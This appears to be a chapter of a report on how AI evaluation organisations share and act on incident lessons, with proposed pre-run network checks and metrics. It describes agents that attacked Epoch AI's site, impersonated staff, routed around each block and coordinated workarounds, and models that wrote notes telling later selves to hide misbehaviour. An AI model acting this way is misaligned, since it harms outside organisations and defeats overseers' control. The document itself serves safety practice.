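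Gold Eagle has much of what a clearing body needs, but it handles software flaws and leaves incidents to other channels. It could have passed on the flaw that OpenAI's agents found in their proxy. The warning signs that OpenAI's staff had noticed beforehand would have been outside its scope, although other evaluators could have learned more from them than from the flaw.

About 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called in October for an international body that would set standards for containing AI models with advanced hacking abilities and keep a registry of significant security incidents. They think the registry should eventually be public, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. A public registry would make it harder for a company to stay silent as Google did, but companies would probably report less to it than to a confidential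 body. In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and publishes its findings, while the ASRS takes confidential reports of the far more numerous mistakes that don't lead to accidents. If AI gets only a public registry, companies will still need a confidential place to report near misses and faulty graders.

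## Acting on a lesson from elsewhere and checking that it worked

Nuclear operators send inspectors to check whether a plant has applied the industry's lessons. Nobody does this for AI evaluators, so how much a lesson prevents depends on what its recipients do with it. In October 2026, about three months after the Hugging Face breach became public, agents that an evaluation company was testing repeatedly probed another organisation's live website. Other evaluators had already published advice that, if followed, would probably have prevented this.

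### What a recipient has to do

An organisation first has to decide who receives lessons. Warnings come from suppliers, institutes, competitors and newspapers, and they easily end up with someone who can't act on them, as happened inside OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach. Whoever receives them needs the authority to pause a test, and a deputy for when they are away.

That person then decides whether the lesson applies. Marking each condition in the sender's record as present, absent or unknown in their own organisation's tests is safer than comparing only vendors and types of test. With that simpler comparison, an evaluator that doesn't use Irregular or doesn't test hacking could dismiss the summer's lessons too quickly. A condition should be marked absent only if someone has checked the machine. Before July, Anthropic's staff would probably have marked an open internet connection as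 absent, because their own prompts stated that there was none.

If the conditions match, the same failure may already have happened, so the recipient should search its past runs. In October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, checked whether OpenAI's agents had affected its sites, as they had others. It found unauthorised activity, including edits to its wikis, according to a statement that Willison (2026) quotes on his blog.

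Next, the recipient changes its procedure and tests the change. Waiting to see whether the failure returns is a poor test when the failure is rare. At the failure rate in Anthropic's July review, an evaluator would have a 65% chance of seeing no failures in 10,000 runs even if the change had done nothing. A quicker test is to recreate the fault deliberately in a harmless setting and see whether the new procedure catches it.

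Lessons about a model's behaviour are harder to test in this way, because models can recognise a test and may behave differently in it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company often turns a known failure into a fixed set of tasks and runs them on each new generation of models. OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. Scores still helped to compare models, since those that did better in the tests tended to do better in real use.

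Finally, the recipient should tell the sender whether the conditions matched, how many past runs it searched, what it changed and how it tested the change. If possible, the sender should be able to repeat the test. UK AISI found a way round all of GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking requests after six hours of expert work. OpenAI replied that it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), UK AISI, which knew the weakness best, was unable to verify the final version.

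### A check before each run

Suppose an evaluator with 60 exercises reads about the breaches in Irregular's tests. It uses another supplier, but its exercises also have invented companies and prompts that mention internet access, so it adds an automatic check before each run. The check compares what the prompt states with what the machine can do:

| Prompt | Machine can reach the internet | Machine cannot reach the internet |
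|---|---|---|
| States that there is no access | Stop. This was the fault in Irregular's tests | Start |
| States that there is access | Start, if someone has approved the access and the prompt sets limits | Stop. The task may be impossible, and the agent may look for another way out |
| Doesn't mention access | Stop until someone has decided whether the exercise needs it | Correct the prompt, then start |

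The mismatch in the second row can produce a score that is too low, and several of the summer's incidents began with an agent that couldn't do its task. Evaluators could easily overlook the mismatch because it seems harmless to outsiders.

The check should run on the same machine and with the same permissions as the agent. It should try every kind of connection the agent could use, since a machine may block one route and leave another open. It also has to be automatic. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation that involves at least thousands of simulations, which is too little time to inspect each machine by hand.

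The software looks up the name of every invented company immediately before the run. Similar names are also a danger, because one model in Irregular's tests went to a site whose name only somewhat resembled the fictional one. The evaluator could register the fictional domain itself, or use an ending such as ".test", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can own a site there, though the model may take such an ending as a sign that the scenario is fake. Neither measure would stop a model from finding a similar name if the connection is open, so the network check matters more.

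The evaluator tests the new procedure by planting two faults. It opens the connection on one machine and gives one exercise the name of a live site that the evaluator owns. If either run starts, the check has failed. A useful reply to the sender might read: "The prompt did not match the network setup in 3 of our 60 exercises. We searched 12,000 past runs and found no contact with outside companies. The new check blocked both planted faults." The search is useful even though it found nothing, because others can add those 12,000 runs to their own when they estimate how rare the failure is.

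### Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI

Trajectory Labs, a small evaluation company, tested what agents do with an impossible task by asking them for the official answers to ten problems that did not exist. The problems were supposedly from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems made by the research organisation Epoch AI. According to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, which describes Trajectory's report, the instructions repeatedly told the agents never to stop or give up, but did not tell them to hack anything or pose as anyone. The agents could reach Epoch's live website. Trajectory identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this independently.

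On October 20, about 40 agents began searching the site for administrator credentials and restricted test records. Epoch's staff noticed the traffic and opened a "hotline" where agents could message them. According to GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?*, a Polish account of both organisations' reports, agents sent 36,411 requests to a decoy that Epoch had set up and 487 messages through the hotline over the next three hours. Some agents posed as real Epoch employees, while others claimed to be engineers or auditors who needed the data.

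Epoch then agreed that the test could continue on a local copy of its site, according to Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni*. Some agents worked out that they were on a copy, found the real site's numeric address and went back to it. Trajectory blocked that address, and the agents found another. Trajectory then configured its network to refuse direct connections to Epoch, and one agent fetched the site's public pages through an outside service. The agents had also set up a shared message board, where they exchanged ways around the restrictions. (Punto Informatico gives the number of agents as 80, which may be the total for the whole experiment.)

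Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October and reports that the agents accessed no private data. Trajectory suspended all its safety tests on November 2.

### Where the lesson got lost

Trajectory could not have received the lesson through the Frontier Model Forum's private exchange, but its staff had probably seen at least some of the public reports, because the company was studying how agents respond to impossible tasks. It is unclear which ones they had read. In August, UK AISI had advised other evaluators to restrict internet access, watch tests as they run and assume that a capable model may act beyond its task. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* also reported that UK AISI's agents may have turned to unusual methods because their tasks were nearly impossible. On September 30, three weeks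 before the first event, the research lab Transluce described agents that had probed US government websites and made two crude, failed hacking attempts, one of them on a Canadian archive (Anews' *AI agents attempted to hack US and Canadian government websites, researchers say* (2026)).

More likely, the lesson didn't seem to apply. The summer's best-known incidents happened in hacking tests, some of them with the models' safeguards reduced. Trajectory was testing alignment, with the model's built-in protections on and internet access provided deliberately, so advice to check that a closed environment is really closed would have seemed irrelevant. Comparing the test conditions would have shown that the lesson did apply, because Trajectory's test, like some of UK AISI's runs, combined a live internet connection with a task that had no permitted solution.

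This can't explain the agents' return to the site after October 20. By then Trajectory had its own incident to learn from, and it changed the test, but it blocked only the routes the agents had already used. A network that allows connections only to an approved list, in this case the local copy, would have closed all the routes described above at once. Someone at Trajectory could also have tried to reach the real site from a test machine before restarting the agents. Trajectory seems to have accepted the lesson but not fully acted on it or tested its fix well enough.

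Staffing made this worse. According to *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026), Trajectory's report describes a gap in oversight when a manager went on medical leave. At a small company, only one person may know why a restriction exists, which is a good reason to enforce the restriction in software.

### Epoch's three minimum standards

In its report, Epoch proposed three minimum standards for evaluators: informed consent before a test, active monitoring during it and full reporting afterwards.

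Asking for consent would have helped most in the first event. If Trajectory had asked, Epoch could have refused or supplied a copy of its site from the start. But an evaluator can ask only the organisations it expects its agents to contact. Nobody could have asked the companies in Irregular's tests, because no one knew the agents would find them. So asking for consent protects outsiders only if the network also blocks agents from reaching anyone who hasn't given it.

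Monitoring counts as active only if someone can stop the test. Epoch's own staff noticed the first event, but relying on a target to protect itself is a poor substitute for having a monitor at the evaluator.

Both organisations reported well. They published on the same day in mid-November, less than four weeks after the first event, which was faster than OpenAI had been with any of its six cases in September. Neely argues that each was careful because it knew the other would publish. But this pressure depends on the target noticing the attack, and some of the summer's victims had not. Full reporting should also include the model's developer. Someone informed Google about the tests, but it was not publicly known whether Google had improved the model's protections.

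### Whether tests need the internet

A recipient sometimes cannot simply carry out a lesson, because experts disagree about what it is. After the summer, for example, they disagreed about whether evaluators should let agents use the internet at all.

Irregular defends controlled access because it makes tests more realistic, and UK AISI allowed live access in July for a similar reason (Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*). An unrealistic test may make a dangerous model look safe. Punto Informatico argues from the Trajectory case that evaluators should instead always use fully isolated environments and check them for flaws an agent could exploit. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI also promised to restrict internet access and build more isolated environments, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. It has also switched off live access during training,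 after agents working together on a spreadsheet passed it to each other through a public file service (Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*).

The Trajectory case supports both sides. Some agents recognised the local copy, and a model that knows its surroundings are artificial may behave differently, which is the loss of realism that Irregular worries about. But those agents also used their remaining internet access to go back to the real site.

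Neither policy would have been enough by itself in the summer. OpenAI's agents escaped even though they had no direct internet access. Irregular's case for controlled access doesn't justify the breaches in its own tests, because Irregular says the access in those tests was unintentional. Both sides can agree that access should be a deliberate decision and that the prompt should describe it correctly. A recipient can adopt both practices immediately, and the check described above works under either policy.

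For the rest, UK AISI's new rule that staff must justify internet access seems sensible. They should specify what the agent needs. If it needs software tools, the evaluator can put copies of them inside the closed environment. If staff still think the test would be unrealistic, they can run one exercise both ways, with copied tools and with supervised access, and compare the success rates. If the rates are about the same, the live connection adds danger and little information. If the rate is much lower in the closed version, the difference shows roughly how far that version underestimates the model. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. Irregular promised a white paper on internet access in August, which would be a good place to include one.

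### How often developers respond to outside findings

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, is the largest count of what companies do with outsiders' findings. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. Of these, 211 reported a problem with an identifiable model or developer that could be a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety policies.

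Of the 179 findings that met the study's criteria for a significant risk, 154 (86%) received no specific and proportionate public response from the company. To count, a response had to be a particular remedy, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document the remedy publicly and explicitly credit the finding.

That definition makes 14% a minimum. A company that quietly fixed a problem, or announced the fix without mentioning the evaluator, counts as not having responded. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154, the real share would be 57%. Companies had also had only a few months to respond to findings from the summer of 2026. The study covers findings about models and developers, so it is only indirect evidence about lessons on testing, which are often meant for another evaluator.

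Still, if a company fixed one of the 154 problems without saying so, the evaluator that reported it can't tell from the public record whether to test for it again, and other developers don't learn which remedy worked. Governments did not fill the gap. The study found that 40 of the 211 findings had some use in policy, but only one case involved binding action. It compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal mechanisms for response, verification and follow-up. Requiring companies to reply, even if only to say they disagree, would be a simple first step.

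### Measuring whether sharing works

Organisations that exchange lessons could follow each one with a few simple figures:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Time to last fix | Date on which the last affected recipient finished its repair, minus the date on which anyone first detected the fault |
| Recurrence | 1,000 × runs in which the fault occurred again ÷ runs searched |
| Reply rate | Recipients who replied ÷ recipients who received the lesson |

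The time to last fix in Irregular's case was at most a week, since Anthropic found the first suspicious transcripts on July 23 and Irregular had resolved the issue before July 30. But the earliest breach was in January, so the delay before detection needs a separate figure.

This measure also requires a list of recipients. When UK AISI published its lessons in August, nobody recorded who had read them, so there is no way to date the last fix or even to tell whether Trajectory was a recipient. Even with a list, one organisation that never answers can prevent the measurement from ever finishing. Publishing the median time along with the number of recipients who haven't finished is therefore better.

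A reply of "this doesn't apply to us, because we don't run hacking tests" should count towards the reply rate. The sender could then answer that the fault has nothing to do with hacking. A high reply rate doesn't prove that anyone fixed anything, but the sender can call the organisations that haven't replied.

OpenAI has published figures on how often one fault recurred across two models. In training, some models wrote summaries that instructed their later selves to hide mistakes or misbehaviour. According to Mediafax, OpenAI's monitoring found this in 2.15% of the summaries it checked for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra. The drop is encouraging, but a repair is only one possible cause. The models differ in many ways, and a model that hid its intentions better would also produce a lower figure.

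The unit of counting also matters. UK AISI points out that the 19 unauthorised actions in its July test were not separate incidents and came mainly from one sustained effort by a single agent. Counting actions would make that test look worse than counting runs.

Better detection can distort recurrence even more. The rate that an evaluator reports is the true rate multiplied by the share of faults it detects. In this invented example, a lesson works and the evaluator improves its monitoring at the same time:

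| | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| True faults per 1,000 runs | 4 | 2 |
| Share detected | 25% | 90% |
| Reported faults per 1,000 runs | 1 | 1.8 |

Applying the lesson has halved the number of faults, but the reported rate has risen by 80%. A manager who sees only the last row might abandon a change that worked, and staff might conclude that it is safer not to look for faults. The same problem affects the public totals. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) cites a report from September that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had got around monitors or safeguards, far more than anyone had disclosed. But both companies had started to search much harder, so the number isn't enough to conclude that their models had become worse.

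An evaluator can estimate its detection rate by planting faults. If it hides 20 known examples among its transcripts and the monitoring finds 18, the detection rate is about 90%, and dividing the reported 1.8 by 0.9 gives a true rate of 2. Planted faults are probably easier to find than real ones, so the true rate is probably higher. If the evaluator has kept the old transcripts, a better method is to run the new monitoring on them as well, so that both periods have the same detection rate.
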